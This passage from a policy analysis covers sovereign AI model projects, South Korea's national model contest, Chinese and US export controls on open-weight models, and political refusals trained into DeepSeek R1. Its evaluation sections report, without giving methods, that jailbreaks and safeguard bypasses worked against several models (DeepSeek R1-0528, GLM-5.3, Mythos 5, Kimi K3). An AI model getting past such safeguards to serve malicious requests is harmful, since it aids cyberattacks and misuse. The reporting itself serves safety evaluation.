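The smaller Nemotron version gained less, rising from 46.9 to 51.6 overall, and its Burmese score is still only 10.6. *SEA-LION-v4.8* describes improvements in all seven languages, but its own figures show Thai falling to 62.6 from the Nvidia base model's 62.9. AI Singapore both trains the models and runs the test, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing. The larger model's gains in Burmese and Tamil are big enough that they probably reflect a real improvement.

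### What carried over and what did not

Much of AI Singapore's investment is in data and tests rather than weights. The data list for *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B* includes web text collected for the first version of SEA-LION. The Qwen version of May 2026 and the Nemotron version of September both used a later collection of instructions and answers, SEA-Instruct-2602. The team can also reuse its tests to compare candidate base models before choosing one.

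The people credited on AI Singapore's models have also stayed largely the same across base models. Of the 29 people credited on the download page of *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B*, 24 also appear on the page of *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, which came out more than a year later and uses a base model from a different supplier.

The team has to repeat the training each time it changes the base model. Further training of the small Llama 3.1 model took 64 chips 136 hours, or about 8,700 chip-hours. Ng and colleagues report that Gemma 2 took ten days on a cluster that had taken about six days for Llama, plus 1,350 chip-hours of instruction training. Further training of the two Nemotron models took less computing time, roughly 3,700 and 6,000 chip-hours, partly because they activate only a tenth of their parameters for each token.

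Some of the techniques also tie a version to its supplier. The team restores skills lost in further training by *merging*, which combines the weights of several models and only works well if they share a base. It merged an earlier SEA-LION into the Llama 3.1 version, but could not have used that model for the Gemma version. The 2026 versions rely on *distillation*, which trains a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for each next token. This is much simpler if both use the same tokenizer. The Qwen version was distilled from a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Nemotron version from a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron. AI Singapore therefore needed two open models from each supplier, one to adapt and a far larger one to distil from.

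Even the reusable data may be subject to a supplier's terms. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 generated 5 million of the 7.3 million instruction examples that Ng and colleagues used in the second stage of instruction training. If the 2026 collection still includes any of the Gemma examples, Google could argue that the clause on outputs in its older Gemma terms applies to a SEA-LION model built on Qwen.

Safety work doesn't carry over automatically either. On the download pages for both the 70-billion-parameter Llama version and the newer Qwen one, AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned the model for safety and leaves that to users. In 2026 it released SEA-Guard, a set of filter models that users can add to any version.

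### How much more it costs to start from scratch

A common rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations needed for training as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every parameter takes about two operations to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The first two rows of results below are illustrative estimates that use this rule and assume each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The last row gives figures that two real projects reported.

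| | Further training | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 200 billion | 15 trillion |
| Operations (illustration) | 8.4 × 10²² | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours (illustration) | 58,000 | 4.4 million |
| Chip-hours (reported) | 76,000, Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | About 6 million, Apertus 70B |

Because the parameter counts are the same, the ratio depends only on the tokens, and 15 trillion is 75 times 200 billion. The reported figures give a ratio of 79. Both projects got roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip. That is slower than the illustration assumes, but the ratio is still nearly right because the speed was about the same for both.

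The from-scratch figure comes from Switzerland's Apertus, a model trained at two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the rule gives, and estimates that a run takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips. Neither reported figure includes salaries, data preparation or earlier, smaller trial runs.

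South Korea's science ministry expects to spend about 40 billion won per team on processors for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. If that pays for about 1,000 chips per team, as the price suggests, each team gets 4.4 million chip-hours at roughly 9,000 won (just under $7) each. At that rate, the SEA-LION run would cost about half a million dollars and the Apertus run about $40 million. Both estimates are probably high, because the projects used older chips, which rent for less.

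The extra money gave the Swiss team the training data and method for its model, which AI Singapore lacks for its versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used only openly available text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it in languages other than English. They also removed a website's pages from older collections if its owner had asked AI crawlers to stay away by January 2025. They published their training code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model, so another team could remove a document it objected to and rebuild the model.

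AI Singapore then adapted the smaller Apertus model, whose training data is documented and openly available. It got a base close to what it had wanted in 2023, without paying for the original training.

### South Korea's rule and Naver's encoder

South Korea launched its contest in June 2025. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) gives the target as at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The government chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to support them with chips and data while eliminating the weakest in stages. *전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니* (윤, 2026) puts the project at 530 billion won.

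The ministry wanted domestic models whose developers had done everything from the design to the main training run, so a fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify. That rule would exclude every SEA-LION model since the second version, but it did not specify how to treat a model with a few foreign parts.

Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs South Korea's biggest search engine, had entered a model that handles images as well as text. Such a model needs an *encoder*, a smaller network that turns pictures into numbers the language model can use. Around New Year, outside developers compared Naver's encoder with the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and found the weights more than 99 percent similar, which would not happen if the two had been trained separately from random starting values.

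Naver acknowledged using the Qwen encoder. It said it had trained the language model itself, had its own encoder technology, and had chosen a proven outside component for efficiency and compatibility. The ministry removed Naver from the contest on 15 January 2026. Naver's scores had been good enough to advance, but the ministry held that a team may build on open-source work only if it resets the weights and trains them itself. NC AI was eliminated in the same round because its scores were too low.

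Naver's removal is hard to justify by its exposure to Alibaba alone. Alibaba could not have recalled or switched off the encoder, and Naver could have replaced it with its own at a small fraction of the cost of retraining the whole model. The rule makes more sense as a way of building skill, because a company that has trained every part knows how to repair or replace each one, and the state was paying for that experience. But entrants needed to know the standard beforehand, and the ministry spelled out the condition about resetting weights only after the dispute began.

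### The accusations against Upstage and SK Telecom

On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean startup Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. Ko had compared the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale numbers as they pass through the network, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

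A similarity of 0.99 is very weak evidence of copying for these weights. Developers usually start them all at 1, and training often leaves them fairly close together. If each number in two unrelated lists is 1 plus independent random variation of about 10 percent, the expected similarity is roughly 1 / (1 + 0.1²), or 0.99. Upstage held a public session the next day and showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model. These are much better evidence because a copied model would have started out already trained. Ko apologised soon afterwards.

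Critics also pointed out that some of Upstage's code for running its model came from Zhipu, and that SK Telecom's model resembled DeepSeek's in its design and in the code for running it. SK Telecom answered that it had trained all of the model's weights itself, starting from random values. The ministry let both companies advance.

The decisions set a workable test based on trained weights, but it misses some kinds of dependence on foreign work. For instance, a team can train a model on answers written by a foreign model and end up with weights that look entirely original. Apertus would easily pass the Korean test, and hardly anyone would call it a foreign model, even though its developers adapted their tokenizer from one by the French company Mistral and built their training code on Nvidia's.

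The United Arab Emirates moved its K2 Think model from a foreign base model to one of its own. In September 2025 the university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 released the first version, which they made by giving Qwen2.5 additional training in reasoning. The release came months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a data-centre project with American partners. In January 2026 MBZUAI released a second version on a 70-billion-parameter base that it had trained itself. Using Qwen had given MBZUAI a working product while it was still developing its own base. South Korea's rule did not allow its contestants this option.

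### Where the contest stands

Removing two teams left the ministry one short, so it invited new applications. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to reapply, and the startup Motif Technologies joined in February.

In August, Motif's model scored 47 on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. 서 (2026) notes in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* that LG had led the benchmarks in the first round. Five days after that report, the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three, according to Lee (2026) in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

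The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. A government benchmark counted for 15, expert scores for 35 and user scores for 25, and the gaps between teams were small in all four parts. The ministry said that Motif had been weaker on usability. The company filed an objection and asked for its detailed scores, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), but the number of teams stayed at three.

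By the autumn the government had begun to doubt that the contest could produce a frontier model. It considered dropping the final evaluation, then decided to continue the contest and start a separate programme. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expects two finalists in February 2027 and the new programme in March. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, puts the new programme's budget at 4.7 trillion won, about nine times that of the contest, and says the existing project will shift towards industry-specific models. Of the new budget, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, so a model with no foreign weights would still depend on an American company's chips.

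Edaily's *내년 독파모 3차 모델 나오면 국방에 즉시 적용해야* (2026) reports a call in November for the government to quickly adapt the contest's third-round models for military operations and administration. If the army uses the Korean models, the government won't have to worry about a ban on military use like the one in Meta's Muse licence.

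## Beijing and Washington: government controls on open-weight models

South Korea's new programme relies on Nvidia processors, and the American government could block their export. In 2026 governments began to treat finished models as exports they could block, too. The US Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June, and in October China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the most capable Chinese models. Adopters of Llama or Qwen now have to guess what the US or Chinese government will let Meta or Alibaba publish, as well as what the company will want to publish.

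### Announcement No. 48

China keeps a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. The catalogue has affected AI before. In August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business under pressure from Washington, Chinese ministries added personalised content recommendation to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to sell TikTok's algorithm.

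On 16 October 2026 the ministries published Announcement No. 48, which combines a proposal with a rule that took effect the same day. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Of the 40, 23 are in AI and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The comment period closed on 15 November.

Under the rule already in force, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses one for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces in full the Commerce Ministry's questions and answers on the rule. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The rule also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October, so a Chinese supplier with a contract to deliver several versions of a listed model to a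 foreign ministry would have to register the remaining deliveries.

*Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) points out that registration is not a licence. The ministry says it wants to learn about demand for these exports and guard against risks. In practice, registration gives it a record of what companies plan to send abroad before it settles the final rules.

The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Token Runner checked the ministry's pages on 28 October and found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue, and neither seems to have appeared by early December. That is not surprising, since the ministries took about a year to finish the revision they proposed in December 2022 and a little over six months to finish the one they proposed in January 2025.

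### Which models would need a licence

The draft restricts a large model if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Other items depend on the training data or on what a system can do:

| Technology | Treatment in the draft |
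|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| Models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restricted |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| Other advanced agents, with thresholds of 20 planning steps, 60 simultaneous agents and 200 tools | Restricted |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
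| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below | Restricted |

The numerical thresholds come from Token Runner, the ban on sensitive agents from 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), and the rule on important data from The Next Web's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a broader and less sensitive category. Suppliers keep their training data private, so an adopter cannot check whether it includes either kind. A ministry that builds on a small Chinese model could find that the next version needs a licence because it was trained on such data, which the ministry could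 not have discovered itself.

The Chinese draft's computing threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is the same one the Biden administration chose when it introduced export controls on model weights in January 2025. Just Security describes those controls, which the Trump administration dropped that May, as covering only closed models. The Chinese draft also covers open releases, although on easier terms.

Few national projects work with models anywhere near 10²⁶ operations. Switzerland's Apertus took about a fifteenth of that. By the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with 27 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3, takes:

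6 × (2.7 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a seventeenth of the threshold. AI Singapore built its May 2026 version of SEA-LION on a Qwen model of this size. Alibaba could probably supply AI Singapore with a similar successor to that model without needing a licence, unless the data rules applied.

The ranking test is much less predictable because it depends on other companies' models. A model could be ninth on the day its developer finishes it and twelfth a month later, when it would no longer need a licence on this ground. Public evaluations also disagree. If a model is in the top ten for coding but not for general knowledge, someone will have to decide which ranking counts.

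### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and outside evaluators placed it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. K3 would meet two of the three tests, but Moonshot published it before the draft existed, and the ministry proposes to exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Governments that have downloaded K3 can keep it, and others can still download it.

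Suppose Moonshot trains a successor with the same number of parameters. That model would be 800 billion parameters over the line, whatever its ranking. The computing test might not catch it, because the largest open models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count towards the operations. If the successor activated 50 billion parameters per token and Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the training would take:

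6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about an eighth of the threshold, so a model like this would come under the controls through the parameter test, even before anyone had evaluated it.

Whether Moonshot could supply the model to a foreign government would then depend on how it did so:

| How Moonshot supplies the successor | Treatment once the draft takes effect |
|---|---|
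| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign ministry | Ordinary licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Offers it through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | No licence |

If Moonshot published the weights before the new catalogue took effect, it would only have to register. The model would then be public technology, and the ministry could not bring it back under control by finishing the catalogue later.

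For open releases, the ministry promises automatic licences and says companies will "basically" be able to export as soon as they report. In trade law, automatic licensing normally means the government approves every application that meets the formal requirements. For an ordinary technology licence in China, a company first gets permission to negotiate, then applies again with the signed contract. That procedure suits a sale to a foreign government but makes little sense for files on Hugging Face, where there is no contract and the supplier doesn't know who will download them.

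The ministry's answers do not define "open source", though Chinese officials and companies routinely use the term for models released with weights but no training data. The exclusion for API access applies to restricted models, so suppliers should not assume that it covers prohibited ones. Even an automatic licence has to come from the government, so if Beijing became worried about a particular release, it could narrow this concession far more easily than it could create a licensing system from nothing.

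The terms also favour some countries. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), an account from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that China will give further support to exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Membership could matter to a government that wants unpublished weights or engineers to help install them, but it would not matter much to one content with published weights, which anyone can download.

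### DeepSeek and MiniMax

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The next day, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters.

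The word "rights" overstates what the companies gained. Both companies' models were already in use around the world, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, and the companies had only met a registration requirement. The episode shows that the ministry expects companies to register open releases as well as private deals, and that at least two could do so within a week. It shows little about how the ministry would handle a licence application for a much stronger model.

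### Closing access or licensing openness?

Two weeks before the draft was released, Fedasiuk (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. After the release, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS was more cautious. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, he describes the draft as a sign of "a potential shift" in Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

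There are good reasons to expect such a shift. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that openness and security become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, because nobody can withdraw an open model after release if it turns out to be dangerous. Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its release. Earlier that month, the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release.

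Other writers think Beijing wants to supervise open releases but has no current plan to stop them. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it can stop them. ChinaTechNews similarly concludes that the government wants to control how the technology spreads.

The best evidence for this view is that the October draft is much softer than the ideas officials discussed in July. Officials considered barring public release then, but the draft gives open releases automatic licences. They also asked whether to stop foreign manufacturers from producing advanced chips designed by Chinese companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The draft gives automatic licences to companies that send their designs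 abroad for manufacture. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries changed some of the AI items after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian is close to the government and had good reason to present the process as reasonable, but the comparison with July supports what the lawyers said.

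China also gains much from open releases. The Jamestown Foundation explains that Beijing cannot match American hardware, so it releases models and lets developers around the world improve them, which partly offsets the effect of American chip controls. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that a country that runs an open model on its own machines pays for the computing itself. These advantages would shrink if Chinese companies had plenty of chips, and Beijing would then have less to lose by closing its best models.

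Cyberattacks seem a more plausible trigger for a future crackdown than dissidents' use of open models, which is a common explanation. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press that the Communist Party is unlikely to restrict open releases for fear of dissidents, because it already controls who gets online in China and how people reach a large audience. The ministry's explanation focuses on malicious code and critical infrastructure, and RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, reports that Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 is almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. The draft restricts AI for finding vulnerabilities under a separate item, so a successor to GLM-5.2 might need a licence even if it were small.

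So far, the evidence suggests that "licensing openness" describes the policy better than "closing access". But an adopter that needs the next flagship is more exposed than it was in September, because its supplier will need the government's permission as well as a commercial reason to publish. The first useful test will come when a company tries to publish a model above the thresholds after the catalogue takes effect. A refusal, or a wait of several months, would support Fedasiuk's prediction. A fall in the number of open flagships would not be enough evidence by itself, because Alibaba was already keeping some of its best models closed before the government required any licence.

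### Washington's order against Anthropic

The American government acted earlier and much more abruptly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release. Amazon had reported that researchers could get around Mythos 5's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An earlier Lawfare article notes that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips used to train one.

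Both models were closed, so a foreign ministry that had built a public service on Fable 5 would have had no copy to keep running. The same order could not have covered a downloaded copy of Llama, partly because of the exemption for published technology that let Huawei keep Android's code. However, weights that a US company such as Meta has trained but not released are not yet public, so Washington could in principle delay or prevent their release with an order like the one against Anthropic.

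Competitors quickly used the episode in their marketing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the next day and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats all three announcements as responses to the order. That is probably true of the marketing, but training a strong model takes more than a day or two, so at least the first two models must have been nearly ready before the order.

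Executives told Politico that the order might also undercut the government's programme for exporting complete American AI systems, according to IAPP. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former US official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least on the margin. These forecasts were made within weeks of the order, and CNAS's count, which runs to the middle of the year, ends too early to test them.

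Beijing may have taken the order as an example. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, describes the controls that Chinese officials discussed in July as mirroring it. However, under the US order Anthropic's customers lost access within days of the release, while Beijing gave Chinese companies a draft and a month to comment, and required them to register in the meantime.

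### What Washington might do about Chinese models

American officials have also considered limiting the use of Chinese models. After DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of AI models from China, including open ones. According to AKE, the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reopened the debate over whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property by training their models on the outputs of American ones.

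Supporters of restrictions worry about security and competition. In an August article, CNAS (2026) argues that the Chinese military's use of Chinese open-weight models threatens Americans, and that the models' spread among American firms is displacing American open-source developers. Some China hawks fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on them. Other governments have the same fear about both Chinese and American suppliers.

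American companies have good commercial reasons to resist restrictions on Chinese models, which are cheaper than those of OpenAI and Anthropic and good enough for many jobs. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter in August that defended open-weight models as part of American leadership in AI. Defending open weights in general is easier for an American company than defending Qwen by name, but the letter is still relevant because a rule against all open-weight models would also affect Meta, Nvidia and the firms that build on their releases.

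By November the administration was considering a much milder measure. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026) that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage the use of these models without imposing a ban that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. American officials had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

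The report also gives examples of organisations that such a rule might embarrass. Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer-service agent, although it said that it runs mostly on American models and uses the Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Two House committee chairmen have sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency that broke the story, uses a heavily retrained version of Qwen. An American government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

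A ban on open-weight models would be hard to enforce. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement one. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For models that are already public, the obvious chokepoints are the large companies that host and sell them.

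Sanctions would also face a legal obstacle. The American law behind most sanctions does not let the president block the import of "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this limit when they stopped the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A court might treat freely published weights as informational materials, or it might find them purely functional, as Henderson and Lemley suggest for copyright. Paying a sanctioned company for hosting or support would be easier to prohibit than downloading free weights.

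### What reaches a third country

Consider a ministry outside both China and the United States that has built a public service on a Chinese model:

| Measure | Existing copy | Next version | Cloud host | Trade with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's registration duty (in force) | No effect | Supplier registers if the model is listed | Supplier registers before licensing a listed model to a foreign host | No effect |
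| China's catalogue (draft) | No effect | Automatic licence if open, ordinary licence if unpublished | Supplier's own cloud abroad may get an automatic licence | No effect |
| US sanctions on suppliers (threatened) | Probably none | Harder to get from American sites | American hosts would probably drop the model | Risk for firms that pay the supplier |
| US disclosure rule (under discussion) | No effect | No effect | No direct effect | American customers might have to disclose |
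| US rule on remote access (issued 16 November) | No effect | Could slow the supplier's training | New duties for some hosts with Chinese customers | No direct effect |

None of these measures would stop a copy on the ministry's own servers from running.

The ministry could most easily lose access to the next version through China's catalogue, but only if it needed a very large or unpublished model. American sanctions on the supplier would mostly be an inconvenience. Hugging Face, an American company, would probably remove the supplier's account, but the ministry could still download the weights from a Chinese platform such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

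Cloud hosting is more vulnerable because the host may be subject to a different government from the supplier. A ministry that runs Qwen on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud depends on the US government allowing the model, even though Alibaba has published it and China permits it. The ministry could remove that risk by moving its copy to a domestic host, but that host might have its own obligations if it also serves Chinese AI companies. On 16 November, according to CNAS, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, presumably to advanced American chips in data centres outside China. A Malaysian data centre that rents such chips to a Chinese developer might have to check or refuse that customer. This requirement would not apply to running Qwen for the Malaysian government, because the customer would not be Chinese.

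The disclosure plan could affect trade through private companies. If a Singaporean firm sold American hotels a booking assistant built on the Qwen version of SEA-LION, the hotels might have to tell guests that they use Chinese AI, depending on whether the rule covered derivative models. The House investigators' letter to Anysphere, whose Composer 2 model came from a version of Kimi, suggests that some in Congress would want it to cover them. Because AI Singapore regularly changes base models, the firm could instead offer its American customers the version built on Gemma or Nemotron.

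## DeepSeek R1: which upstream controls adopters removed

Export rules determine which Chinese models foreigners can download. Chinese content rules also affect how those models answer, even when a ministry runs them on its own servers. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. By April, two American companies had published derivatives that answered political questions R1 would not.

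Nearly every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests in order to prevent serious misuse. Chinese developers also have to follow their government's political rules, so they train in political refusals too. An adopter abroad may want to remove only the political refusals, so it needs to know whether further training can do that without weakening the others.

### Political rules on the server and in the weights

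China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens state power or national unity. Under a technical standard from February 2024, providers are to compile questions their model should not answer and make sure it refuses at least 95 percent of them. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so they do not bind a ministry in another country that runs R1 itself, but the weights it uses still include whatever DeepSeek trained into them to comply.

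DeepSeek also controls some answers from outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's API on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

The political training in the weights is easiest to see in DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers generated by R1. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a tool to find the subjects a model refuses to discuss, and ran it on both Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's version. The models they tested refused similar requests about illegal activities but differed strongly on politics, with DeepSeek's version refusing subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Since DeepSeek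 started from Meta's weights, its own training is the likely source of those refusals. An adopter's model could therefore acquire Chinese political restrictions through training on a Chinese model's answers, even if it used no Chinese weights.

The political training did more than make the model refuse. DeepSeek's version often stopped reasoning as soon as it started. In a sample of 300 responses, half of them refusals, this happened before 96 percent of the refusals. It also happened before some longer answers that followed the Chinese Communist Party's official positions. A test that only counts refusals would miss those answers.

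DeepSeek probably added most of the refusals late in training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model from the same family, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, and V3 censored about 13 percent of them. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers chose the prompts for R1's refusals. DeepSeek did not disclose its instruction data, as Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) noted in the European Open Source AI Index. Adopters therefore can't look up which training examples caused the refusals, and have to find the affected subjects by asking the model questions.

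### What American evaluators measured

The most detailed government tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests from September 2025 on R1, its May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so DeepSeek's server filters did not affect the results.

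When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These figures measure how well the refusals hold up against someone trying to defeat them, and are little guide to how the models handle plain requests. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 probably did no better.

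CAISI counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many such narratives as the American models. TechRepublic gives V3.1's rates as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

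The language of the question mattered even more in CAISI's next political test, which used more questions and a different sample of narratives. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points when questioned in Chinese, a rate similar to R1-0528's. The rate was 7 percent in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry that tested this model only in English would have missed most of the agreement found in Chinese. The problem might have been very small for a ministry that used the model in Arabic.

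CAISI's 2026 reports focus on capability and misuse. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. The model also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models.

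In that report, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters in place, but tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as it would run on an adopter's own server. This comparison helps a ministry choose between renting an American model and hosting a Chinese one, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from training. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said in August that it had protected its next model, GLM-5.3, with request screening and monitoring, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, a downloaded copy keeps only the training. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

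CAISI belongs to a rival government too. Its parent department controls American chip exports, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" that showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had gone further that April in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which alleges that the model manipulates information "pursuant to Chinese law".

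There are some reasons to trust CAISI's measurements anyway. It publishes results that favour Chinese companies. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and in July it found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute also took part in the tests of Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The government's interests are more likely to affect which questions CAISI asks than its measurements. Its political tests measure agreement with Beijing's talking points, but an Indonesian ministry might also want to know how closely an American model follows Washington's.

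### Perplexity's and Microsoft's versions of R1

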